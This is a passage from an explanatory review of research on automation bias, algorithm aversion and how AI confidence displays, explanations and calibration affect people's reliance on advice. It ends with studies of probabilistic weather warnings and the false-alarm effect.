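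There were 19 of these errors in each condition, but the ten-second limit made them larger. The final estimates in those cases were 28 points from the truth on average with the limit and 19 without it. Experience, which lay people lack, helped somewhat, as pathologists with more years in the job moved less towards the AI's estimates.

### Lay people and a second opinion

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference*, studied lay people using a voice assistant for medical questions. The 81 participants, mostly under 35, read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, then heard a spoken recommendation and answered again. The researchers had scripted the recommendations so that half agreed with the participant's first choice and half contradicted it.

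Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases where the assistant contradicted them and 1.2% of cases where it agreed. Because they so rarely changed it when the assistant agreed, nearly all the changes in the other cases were due to the contradiction. A human-sounding voice and a flat mechanical one had the same effect, although participants rated the human-sounding voice as more trustworthy.

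The researchers did not score any diagnosis as right or wrong, so these results don't prove automation bias. A person who has little idea what the symptoms mean may be wise to take a second opinion. The changes in confidence are more worrying. Average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42 when the assistant agreed but hardly fell when it disagreed. Participants who switched were slightly more confident in the assistant's diagnosis than they had been in their own. Agreement was not evidence about the patient, since the assistant would have been just as likely to agree with a different choice. Participants could not have known this, but people who use real assistants often don't know how much weight to give agreement either.

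### Detectors that lead people into their own mistakes

Deepfake detection allows a stricter test, because each image is either genuine or fake. In his master's thesis, *The Impact of Neural Network Visualizations on User Decision Making*, Brna (2025) asked 204 people to judge images of faces. One group had no help, another saw a detector's percentage, and a third saw the percentage and a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the detector's answer. Brna describes the participants only as users, and some were his friends, so they were probably mostly lay people. He chose the images so that the detector was wrong about half of them.

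| Median accuracy | No help | Score | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the detector was right | 72% | 78% | 78% |
| When the detector was wrong | 60% | 52% | 57% |

The score raised accuracy by about six points when the detector was right and lowered it by eight when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, and the groups' overall results did not differ significantly. Real detectors are seldom wrong half the time. If the gain and loss stayed the same size, the score would help overall whenever the detector was right about more than 57% of the images. This figure is rough because it comes from medians, but it suggests that even a mediocre detector can help people who are right only two times in three. When the detector is wrong, people still do worse than they would have without the score.

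Participants followed the detector selectively, agreeing with it 85% to 90% of the time when it was right and highly confident, but only about half the time when it was wrong. Some of this difference is due to the images, because faces that are easy for a detector to classify may also be easy for people.

People also agree more often with a verdict of "real" than with one of "fake". Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, recruited 400 lay people in the United States through an online research platform and showed them faces with verdicts from two imaginary detectors, each wrong half the time. The 390 who gave valid responses agreed with 67% to 74% of the "real" verdicts, but only 53% to 63% of the "synthetic" ones. If this pattern holds, people will believe a detector more often when it misses a fake than when it raises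 a false alarm.

Zhou and colleagues did not include a group without a detector, so some participants may have agreed with a verdict because they already thought the same. But participants' trust in the detectors averaged below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and how much a participant trusted them did not predict how often that participant followed the verdicts. Skitka's students also followed an aid they underrated. A company that asks users how much they trust its detector will therefore learn little about how much it sways them.

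### When people ignore good advice

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the ship's crew rejected its combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

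Kahn and colleagues measured both errors in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 lay people from nine countries, including the United States. The lay people were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

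In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, the public switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0% of all trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 18.2% and 8.3%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all trials, so Kahn and colleagues conclude that people ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice.

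The 45% is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would produce only 1,560 trials with advice, whether or not the AI agreed with the person, and the paper reports 1,592. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed. In that case, many of the people who "rejected" correct advice had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

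It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest military training, including training with AI, but the groups also took part at different times, the cadets in 2025 and the public in 2022. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, although the gap between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores. It also made little difference whether the advice came from a machine. The public changed their answers in 12.1% of trials with an AI adviser and 11.1% with a human one, so much of what looks like automation bias here may be a general willingness to take advice.

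Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people favour or distrust algorithms. Yao's (2026) master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, cites two of them. In a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it was still more accurate than a human forecaster. In a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues, people gave more weight to numerical advice from an algorithm than to comparable advice from a person. Most people probably have no fixed attitude to machines, and what they have seen a particular tool do matters more.

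### Whether anything is at stake

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without it. Five of the nine asked crowdworkers questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found no automation bias all gave professionals a task like their own work. A few studies of professionals doing realistic tasks did find the bias, but the evidence was much weaker. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that crowdworkers had no incentive to check the AI's answer.

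This is a good reason to doubt that the rates in online experiments apply to people making real decisions. But the professionals in these studies differed from the crowdworkers in knowledge as well as motivation, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two protected them. A parent reading a child's screening result resembles neither group, because the parent cares a great deal but knows very little. Crowdworkers' haste may also be more typical than it seems, since many teachers and phone users want to finish quickly too. The pilots shut down an engine despite their professional skill, though they were in a simulator, where a mistake could not hurt anyone.

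### Answering first

One remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. A teacher could read the essay and write down a rough probability before opening the detector's report. The score can still influence the teacher afterwards, but it can't shape their first reading. The note also shows how far the teacher's estimate moved, when they might otherwise believe the final figure had been their view all along. If the estimate rose from 20% to 50%, the teacher can ask whether the detector deserves that much weight.

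According to Ziadeh and Knoche, studies have found that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. They also report that forming a view first can help people make more accurate decisions and rely on AI more appropriately, accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Answering first has drawbacks. A person's own first answer can also act as an anchor, so they may cling to it even when it is wrong. If the machine makes the same mistake, its agreement can make them surer of it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI estimate that matched a pathologist's own error reinforced it. The method guards well against omission errors because the person looks at every case, but this takes time, and the machine no longer saves any work. Some of Washington State's instructors used flags to choose which essays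 to compare with a student's earlier writing, and answering first would mean comparing all of them. The method is also of no use for a scam warning that appears while the phone is ringing.

### Slowing people down

Some products could instead make people pause, for example by delaying the advice or showing it only on request. Yao cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced over-reliance, though people liked them less. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite another study in which people who had 25 seconds disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people who had 10. This benefit of extra time is consistent with the pathologists' results, but a company that sells a product for its speed has little reason to add a delay that users dislike.

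In Yao's study, participants judged whether short news items were true, saw an AI system's verdict, and then judged again. Some also saw the words that had most influenced the verdict, either all at once or one after another. When the words appeared one after another, fewer people moved towards wrong advice. Adding a cue meant to make people question the AI lowered their final agreement with wrong advice, but possibly with correct advice as well. The statistical evidence for both effects was weak, partly because the AI was wrong on few items in each version.

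### Accountability and training

There is little evidence that making people answer for their decisions stops them from relying too much on the machine. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots, it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. Accountability can also make people rely on the machine more. Kentucky's judges followed the state's recommendations more often, which Albright attributes partly to the protection from blame this gave them.

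Training has a better record. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught people about automation bias and the mistakes it causes, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors. People can resist a wrong instruction once they know to doubt it, but when an alert is missing they have no instruction to question. Working in pairs reduced neither error. A second teacher may therefore add no protection unless they read the essay without seeing the detector score.

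Practice with feedback shows people how often a machine is wrong, but no experiment described here tested its effect separately. Skitka's students had two practice sessions with feedback on their performance and still obeyed most of the wrong instructions. Kahn and colleagues cite a review showing that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Practice might therefore work better if it included some of the machine's mistakes. However, people who have just watched a tool fail may stop using it even when it performs better than they do, which is known as algorithm aversion.

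### Explanations

Showing people why a machine reached its answer may help them spot its mistakes, but the evidence from Brna's experiment is mixed. When the detector was wrong, people who saw only its score did significantly worse than the unaided group, while those who also saw a heatmap did not. Brna concludes that heatmaps protect people from blind trust. However, the difference in accuracy between the two aided groups (52% and 57%) was not statistically significant, although the heatmap group did significantly better on a measure that also counted confidence. Participants rated the heatmaps as not very useful.

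A larger study found a mixed result. *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026) tested 381 UK residents, a representative sample of non-experts, on deepfake images. Visual explanations raised both accuracy and trust but did not improve appropriate reliance. Participants often followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice. In Yao's experiment, highlighting the influential words all at once made no difference to wrong advice, and about 61% of final answers matched it with or without the highlighting. (Some of those participants had probably given the wrong answer before they saw the AI's.)

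Yao also cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation helps only if the reader can check it. Highlighting the mouth in a photograph shows where the detector found something, but a lay person who can't tell a real mouth from a generated one has no way to judge whether the detector was right.

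## When the machine shows how sure it is

In principle, a confidence figure is easier to use than an explanation. The figure estimates how likely the machine's answer is to be right. It is closely related to a risk score. For example, a detector that gives an essay a 2% chance of being AI-written could also report "human, 98% confident". Designers expect people to rely on the machine when the figure is high and on their own judgement when it is low. A teacher who is 70% sure that a student wrote an essay would defer to a detector that reports 90% confidence in the opposite, but not to one that reports 55%.

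Showing the machine's confidence helps only if three things are true. The figure has to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers marked 80% are right. The person has to read it that way, and not, for example, take an AI detector's 80% as the share of an essay that AI wrote. And the person needs some information that the machine lacks. On a question with two possible answers, a calibrated machine is never less than 50% confident in the answer it gives. Someone with no additional information would therefore do best to accept every answer, unless one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. For that person, a low figure is mainly a reason to look for more evidence.

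### How people respond to the figure

A 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy is an early and much-cited experiment on confidence displays. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) gives the study's main result as follows: people were more likely to trust the AI's recommendation when its confidence was above 80%, and more sceptical when it was below 60%. The confidence score helped them see when following the advice was risky.

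In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) measured how much this improves decisions. They gave 272 American adults short profiles of Californians, including age, education and weekly working hours, and asked them to judge whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice profiles, everyone judged 40 more and learned after each one whether they had got it right. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

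| What people saw | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| The profile only | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it was right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| The AI's answer and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the people without an AI. People who saw only the AI's answers scored slightly below the 80% they would have got by copying them all. Those who saw the confidence figure got about one more question right than the AI did, so they must have used some knowledge of their own.

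The average combines gains and losses. Behzad and colleagues chose the profiles so that the AI's confidence figure was below 80% for four of its eight mistakes and above 80% for the other four. People who saw the figure were less likely to follow the AI on the first four mistakes, and more likely to follow it on the other four, than people who saw only its answers.

Showing people an AI's confidence can do more harm than good when the AI is weaker. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people sort blurred pictures into 16 categories with help from one of three classifiers. Some people saw only the classifier's top answer, while others saw all the categories shaded in green, with darker shades for higher confidence. The shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier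 but lowered them by 23% with the worst. If 70% of answers were correct without the shading, these changes would bring the share to about 73% with the best classifier and 64% with the worst.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst classifier's confidence was misleading because that classifier was the most poorly calibrated of the three. It was also the least accurate, so they could not tell which problem was responsible. The shading also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which the plain version did not. People using the worst classifier changed their answers more often when they saw the shading, and some may have switched to one of those choices.

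### When the figure points the wrong way

Fregosi and colleagues scripted the AI to control how confident it appeared. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, each with five options. After each answer they saw the AI's suggestion and a phrase describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident in it, and could then change their answer. Ten of the 20 suggestions were right.

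Eight suggestions had a fitting label, either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Seven had a misleading label, either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, and the other five had medium confidence. (Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind "calibrated", although calibration normally describes a whole set of cases, not a single answer.) Seeing the suggestion raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones.

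Some gap was inevitable once people paid attention to the labels. That they did so is more striking, because the high and low labels were right only 8 times out of 15, hardly better than chance. When a correct suggestion came with low confidence, people whose first answer was wrong rejected it more often than they accepted it. Participants also rated high-confidence suggestions as more useful than low-confidence ones (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), while an accurate label raised the rating only from 2.09 to 2.21.

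Even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the answers it marks as 90% certain, and these are the mistakes people are least likely to catch.

A 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues seems to conflict with these results. It found that making an AI look more confident than it was could sometimes improve people's decisions. The results probably differ because the teams distorted confidence in different ways. Fregosi and colleagues gave high confidence to some wrong answers and low confidence to some right ones. Exaggeration might turn 70% into 85%, but the more reliable answers still get the higher figures, and it may make up for people's habit of moving only part of the way towards advice. However, exaggerated figures mislead anyone who takes them literally, such as a teacher who wants to be 95% sure before reporting a student.

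### People's own confidence shifts too

To choose between their own answer and the machine's, people need a sound idea of how reliable they are. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that showing people the machine's confidence disturbs their sense of their own reliability. They gave 270 Americans three rounds of 40 income judgements. Participants worked alone in the first and last rounds and with an AI in the second. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. Without help, the participants were right about 64% of the time.

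In the middle round, people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's average confidence. They gave this rating before seeing the AI's answer to the question, so they were not just reacting to its verdict on that case. The shift was smaller in the last round, without the AI, but did not disappear. The size of the shift was about the same whether the AI gave advice, shared the decision or made it while the participant watched. People's accuracy did not change.

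For 201 of the 270, this was the wrong direction, because they were already more confident than their results justified but less confident than the AI. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time and goes from 70% to 75% sure is closer to the AI's confidence but more overconfident than before. More accurate people tended to be slightly more confident in the first round, but this link was no longer detectable in the later rounds.

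Overconfidence also affects how people take advice. Among people advised by the AI, those whose confidence matched their accuracy least well ignored more of its correct answers and did worse overall. A confident AI may therefore make some people more stubborn, though this evidence is only correlational. The experiment also had no group that answered all 120 questions without an AI, so practice may explain part of the shift in confidence. Practice alone would not easily explain why some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident.

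The shift was smaller among people who learned after each question whether they had been right, and by the last round their confidence was no longer clearly different from its starting level. Behzad and colleagues also gave feedback after every question, which may be one reason their confidence display worked well. Teachers rarely get such feedback because they seldom find out for certain who wrote an essay.

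### Why calibration may not be enough

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that a sensible person can make bad decisions even when the machine's confidence score is perfectly calibrated. They call a person sensible if more confidence, whether the person's own or the machine's, never makes that person less willing to act. For example, a sensible teacher who would question a student about an essay with a score of 60% would also do so if the score were 70%, or if the essay had seemed more suspicious to the teacher.

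A confidence figure can be calibrated over all cases but wrong within groups that the decision maker can tell apart. Suppose a teacher reads 300 essays and notes which ones look suspicious before opening the detector's report.

| Detector's score | Teacher's first impression | Essays | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Not suspicious | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| 10% | Suspicious | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| 60% | Not suspicious | 50 | 45 (90%) |
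| 60% | Suspicious | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| 90% | Not suspicious | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 90% | Suspicious | 90 | 81 (90%) |

The detector is perfectly calibrated, since AI wrote 10 of the 100 essays scored 10%, 60 of the 100 scored 60%, and 90 of the 100 scored 90%. The teacher's impressions are useful too, as 65% of the essays the teacher finds suspicious are AI-written, compared with 42% of the others. But among the essays scored 60%, students wrote most of the suspicious ones themselves, and AI wrote most of the others. This could happen if formal vocabulary both makes the teacher suspicious and raises the detector's score. An honest student's formal essay might then reach 60% on its vocabulary alone, while a plainer essay would need stronger signs of AI to get the same score.

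Suppose the teacher wants to make as few mistakes as possible with the 100 essays that scored 60%. Treating them all as AI-written gives 40 mistakes, treating none as AI-written gives 60, and treating only the suspicious ones as AI-written gives 80. Treating only the unsuspicious ones as AI-written gives the fewest, 20, but no sensible teacher would think of that, so the best they can do is 40.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that such cases exist for a wide range of costs. To rule them out, they ask for a property called human alignment. Write $h$ for the person's own confidence that the answer is yes and $b$ for the machine's. Then

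$$P(\text{yes} \mid h, b) \le P(\text{yes} \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

If both the person and the machine are at least as confident in one case as in another, the true chance must be at least as high in the first. The table breaks this rule at 60%, where the chance falls from 90% to 30% as the teacher's suspicion rises. They also prove that when the rule holds exactly, some sensible policy is as good as any other policy, and that small violations do little harm. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment makes it more efficient to learn the best policy.

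One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the machine separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, instead of 60%, the detector would show 30% for the suspicious essays and 90% for the others, and the teacher could then simply follow the score. The software would have to ask for the teacher's impression first, and its developers would need records of both the teacher's impression and the true author for many earlier essays, but few schools have such records.

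Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for the problem in existing data on 471 Americans who had judged paintings, city photographs, possibly sarcastic comments and incomes with an AI's help. The rule held almost perfectly for the city photographs, the only task in which people with advice did better than the AI alone. The four tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution about the comparison.

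*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They saw 21 of the cards, made a guess, saw the AI's confidence that the drawn card was red, and could then change their guess. The AI showed the same figure for two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the figure implied and one with fewer, so its confidence was calibrated on average.

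The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw. One group saw a fair sample, and another saw a skewed one, with too few red cards when the pile had more red than the AI's figure implied and too many when it had fewer. When people's first guess was wrong, the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the group with this skew.

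That comparison may overstate what alignment can do, because the second group also saw misleading cards. Another group gave a fairer test of what a developer could achieve. Their cards were skewed in the same way, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's figure with data from 302 other players. The largest violation of the rule shrank from 20 percentage points to 12, but people's final guesses improved by only about 2 points. The theory may explain why some calibrated displays help less than expected, but so far correcting the figure has helped only a little.

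### Decimals, traffic lights and descriptions

A system can also show its confidence as a colour or a description. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to answer customers' emails by choosing from eight prepared replies that an AI had ranked. Half saw the AI's confidence in each reply as a decimal, and half saw it as a traffic light. The groups differed significantly on three of the ten emails, and on two of these the AI had ranked the wrong reply first.

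On one of the two emails, the top replies scored 0.50 and 0.24, which appeared as yellow and red lights. The second reply was correct, and 96% of the people with decimals chose it, compared with 84% of those with lights. The red light seems to have put people off the right answer. On the other email, the top replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, and both got a yellow light. Here 88% of the people with lights chose correctly, compared with 66% of those with decimals, who could see that one reply scored clearly higher. Decimals did better on one email and lights on the other because of where the cut-offs between colours fell. The groups reported similar mental effort. All the emails came in a fixed order and differed in difficulty, so these two are better as illustrations than as proof.

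*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) compared numbers with descriptions. Participants judged whether an AI had answered a question about a picture correctly. They saw the AI's answer and explanation but not the picture, much like a blind person using such a tool. In one of the paper's examples, the AI was asked what time of day a photograph showed and answered "noon". Its explanation mentioned shadows and a clock, but not the time on the clock.

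Some participants also saw a score for the explanation. It combined the share of visual details that a second AI could confirm with a measure of how well the explanation ruled out other answers. On one of two sets of questions, the score raised people's accuracy by 11 percentage points and reduced how often they believed a wrong answer by 15 percentage points. Renaming the score "AI confidence", or giving it the wrong name, made almost no difference, so people responded to the number rather than what it measured.

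The researchers then replaced the numbers with short texts that listed, for example, which details the second AI had confirmed. People did as well as with the numbers, or slightly better, when the texts covered visual details, with or without the alternative answers. They did worse when the texts covered only the alternative answers. The texts gave reasons as well as a level of confidence, so the comparison does not show whether "fairly confident" works better than "70%".

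He and colleagues also found that, with the same wording on the screen, better-calibrated scores helped people more. Calibration error accounted for about 60% of the differences in people's accuracy. That figure comes from only four sets of scores, but the direction fits the results of Fregosi and colleagues. The participants also had little information of their own because they could not see the picture, so the score mainly helped them sort the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

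### Hedges from chat assistants

Chat assistants usually express confidence in words, such as "I'm not sure, but". Such phrases are probably as open to misreading as "common" on a drug leaflet. A developer could check them much as they would check percentages, by counting how many of the answers given with each phrase were right.

An answer with no hedge can seem more reliable than it is. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that fluent, persuasive text from language models can lead people to accept wrong answers. It also cites an experiment in which opening an answer with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but" reduced this over-reliance. In the puzzle experiment, people were also less likely to adopt a wrong suggestion when the system was only "slightly confident". But they rejected correct suggestions more often too, so a hedge helps only if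 it appears mostly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

Warren and colleagues tested whether a longer explanation of the AI's uncertainty would have more effect. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict, the system's certainty as a percentage, and two documents it had used. Participants chose to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, a second read an explanation of the verdict, and a third got no explanation.

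| The AI's verdict | Share of cases in which people used it |
|---|---|
| Correct | 73% |
| Incorrect | 36% |
| High certainty (above 50%) | 63% |
| Low certainty (below 50%) | 47% |

Neither explanation changed how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Some people who read about the AI's uncertainty found the text confusing. The percentage may have been confusing too. The researchers calculated it from how evenly the model's output was split between "true" and "false", so it was not the probability that the verdict was right. In one example, the system judged a claim about windmills false with 31% certainty, which a reader could take to mean that the claim was 69% likely to be true.

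This result does not contradict the experiment with hedges, because the people in Warren and colleagues' study had other help that left little for an explanation to add. Every group could already see a certainty percentage and could open the documents with one click. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and people said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the AI's certainty in 31%.

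The setting also encouraged people to be careful. In early trials, they concentrated on the documents and neglected the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to make them consider its verdict. Chat assistants more often link to outside pages, and in an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. A parent who asks an assistant about a child's rash will probably behave more like the people in that study, and may have little besides the assistant's hedge to go on.

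## False alarms and probabilities in weather warnings

Weather services have given the public both probabilities and yes-or-no warnings for decades. The US National Weather Service has issued tornado warnings since 1953 (Simmons and Sutter, 2011, *Tornado Warnings*). Someone who reads a hedged answer from a chat assistant may never learn whether it was wrong, but a town knows by morning whether a storm came, and the Weather Service records which warnings came true. Researchers can therefore compare how people respond to warnings with how often those warnings have been right.

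Better forecasts have not been enough to keep people safe. Between 1986 and 2004, the share of American tornadoes that forecasters warned about rose from 25% to 75%, and the average warning time rose from about five minutes to 13 (figures cited by LeClerc, 2014, in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*). Yet a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, despite accurate and timely warnings. When Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, 40% of residents under evacuation orders stayed.

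### Salting the roads

LeClerc and his supervisor, Susan Joslyn, tested whether people decide better when a forecast includes a probability. They published the first results in 2012, and LeClerc's thesis gives the details. In the main experiment, 304 students each played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter days, they saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and could spend $1,000 on salt or do nothing. If they did nothing and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Students who did well earned a few real dollars.

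Salting wastes $1,000 on a mild night and saves $5,000 on a freezing one, so it pays whenever the chance of freezing is above 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%. One group of students saw only the forecast temperature. The others also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, the same chance as a count ("20 out of 100 days like this"), or advice from a computer that applied the 17% rule.

The forecasts were off by about 3°F on average on half of the days and by more than 6°F on the other half. The table covers the 150 students who got the more accurate forecasts first. Its last two columns show how often they salted on the more accurate days when the chance of freezing was just below and just above 17%.

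| Shown with the forecast | Average daily loss compared with the best policy | Trust (1 to 5) | Salted at 10–16% (not worthwhile) | Salted at 17–23% (worthwhile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.1 | 30% | 49% |
| Advice | $293 | 2.2 | 22% | 49% |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.6 | 10% | 35% |
| Count | $205 | 2.8 | 21% | 46% |

Showing the probability as a percentage or as a count cut the losses by about a third and raised trust. Counts did about as well as percentages here, although they helped people a great deal with the mammogram problem, probably because the students only had to compare one number with a limit rather than combine several.

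Probabilities helped most when the forecasts were poor. On days when salting was the right choice, students who saw a probability salted more often with the poor forecasts (72%) than with the accurate ones (64%), because larger errors make a surprise frost more likely and so the probability they saw was higher. Students who saw no probability could not tell that the risk was higher, and they salted less often with the poor forecasts (58%) than with the accurate ones (63%).

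The benefit had two limits. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the percentage salted on only 35% of those nights, less often than those who saw the temperature alone. Students who described their strategy as a probability threshold put it at 27% to 31% on average, and only two mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. The benefit also disappeared among the 134 students who got the poor forecasts first. All four groups then did about equally well, and their trust stayed lower even after the forecasts improved.

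The advice hardly helped, although anyone who followed it would have made the best possible decisions. With the accurate forecasts, the computer recommended salt on 42 of 60 nights, and on 25 of those the temperature stayed above freezing. On average, students followed the advice for three days before abandoning it. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the arithmetic behind the advice to some students and its long-run benefit to others, but neither explanation improved their results or their trust. Advice worked better in a third experiment, where it came with a probability. Students who saw the advice and a probability had expected costs of $1,034 a day when the probability was a percentage and $1,054 when it was a count, compared with $1,121 for students who saw only the temperature. LeClerc suggests that people have their own tolerance for risk and resist advice based on someone else's.

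### How high is a high chance?

The students may have understood what a 20% chance means and still not known whether it was high enough to act on. Schulze, Popovic and Fleischhut (2022), in *How to communicate uncertainty in weather warnings to the public?*, found that people responded to a warning in the same way whether its probability was given in words or numbers. Information about the low probability at which weather services typically issue a warning did help, especially when the probability in question was itself low. A reader who knows that forecasters usually warn at 20% can see that 30% is serious.

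Forecasters are adding probabilities to more of their products. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, a 2022 review led by Joseph Ripberger, gathers more than 300 publications on how to present them. It is a "living" review, meaning researchers can add new studies as they appear.

American tornado warnings still give no probability, only an outline on a map that people are either inside or outside. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments that compared the plain outline with five versions that showed the likelihood of a tornado, three with numbers alone and two with colour. People who saw the probabilities understood the likelihood better and trusted the warning more. But the colours led to several misunderstandings, so a map that shows a probability should at least print the number.

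### The false alarm ratio

Forecasters judge yes-or-no warnings partly by the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be wrong:

$$\text{false alarm ratio} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}} = 1 - \text{positive predictive value}$$

The false alarm ratio is easily confused with the false positive rate, which is the number of false alarms divided by the number of times nothing happened. Almost every hour in every county passes without a tornado, so the false positive rate for tornado warnings is tiny even when most warnings are wrong. Similarly, the AI-text detector in the first section had a false positive rate of only 1%, but 52% of its flags were wrong where AI use was rare.

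About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*). Forecasters warn of about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*). At these rates, forecasters issue roughly 280 warnings for every 100 tornadoes, and about 70 of those warnings are followed by a tornado.

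Officially, a tornado warning is a false alarm if no tornado touches down inside the warned area during the warned period, even if one touches down just outside it. Members of the public often mean something else. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described an event that did not happen as predicted, and 35% described a warning that should not have been issued, for example because a spotter was mistaken. Another 7% thought of a siren test or a fault, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm.

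People also think false alarms are rarer than they are. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% chose 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of those areas. One reason may be that the Weather Service does not announce afterwards that a warning was false, so residents have to decide for themselves. Someone who saw a violent thunderstorm may well think the tornado warning was right.

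### Crying wolf about frost

The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to respond less to warnings after false alarms. If it is strong, a weather service could save lives by warning less often, because people would take the remaining warnings more seriously. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this idea with the road-salting game in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*.

The game lasted 60 days, and the penalty for an unsalted freezing night was $5,000, so salting was worth the cost when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. All but one group of students got advice from a computer, and the researchers varied the chance of freezing at which it began to recommend salt. Half of the students with advice also saw the probability of freezing. The table shows what students' decisions would cost on average in the long run, based on the 354 students whose data LeClerc analysed.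 Students without advice averaged $1,084 a day.

| Salt recommended from | Nights with a recommendation | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights without one (of 18) | Daily cost, advice only | Daily cost, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

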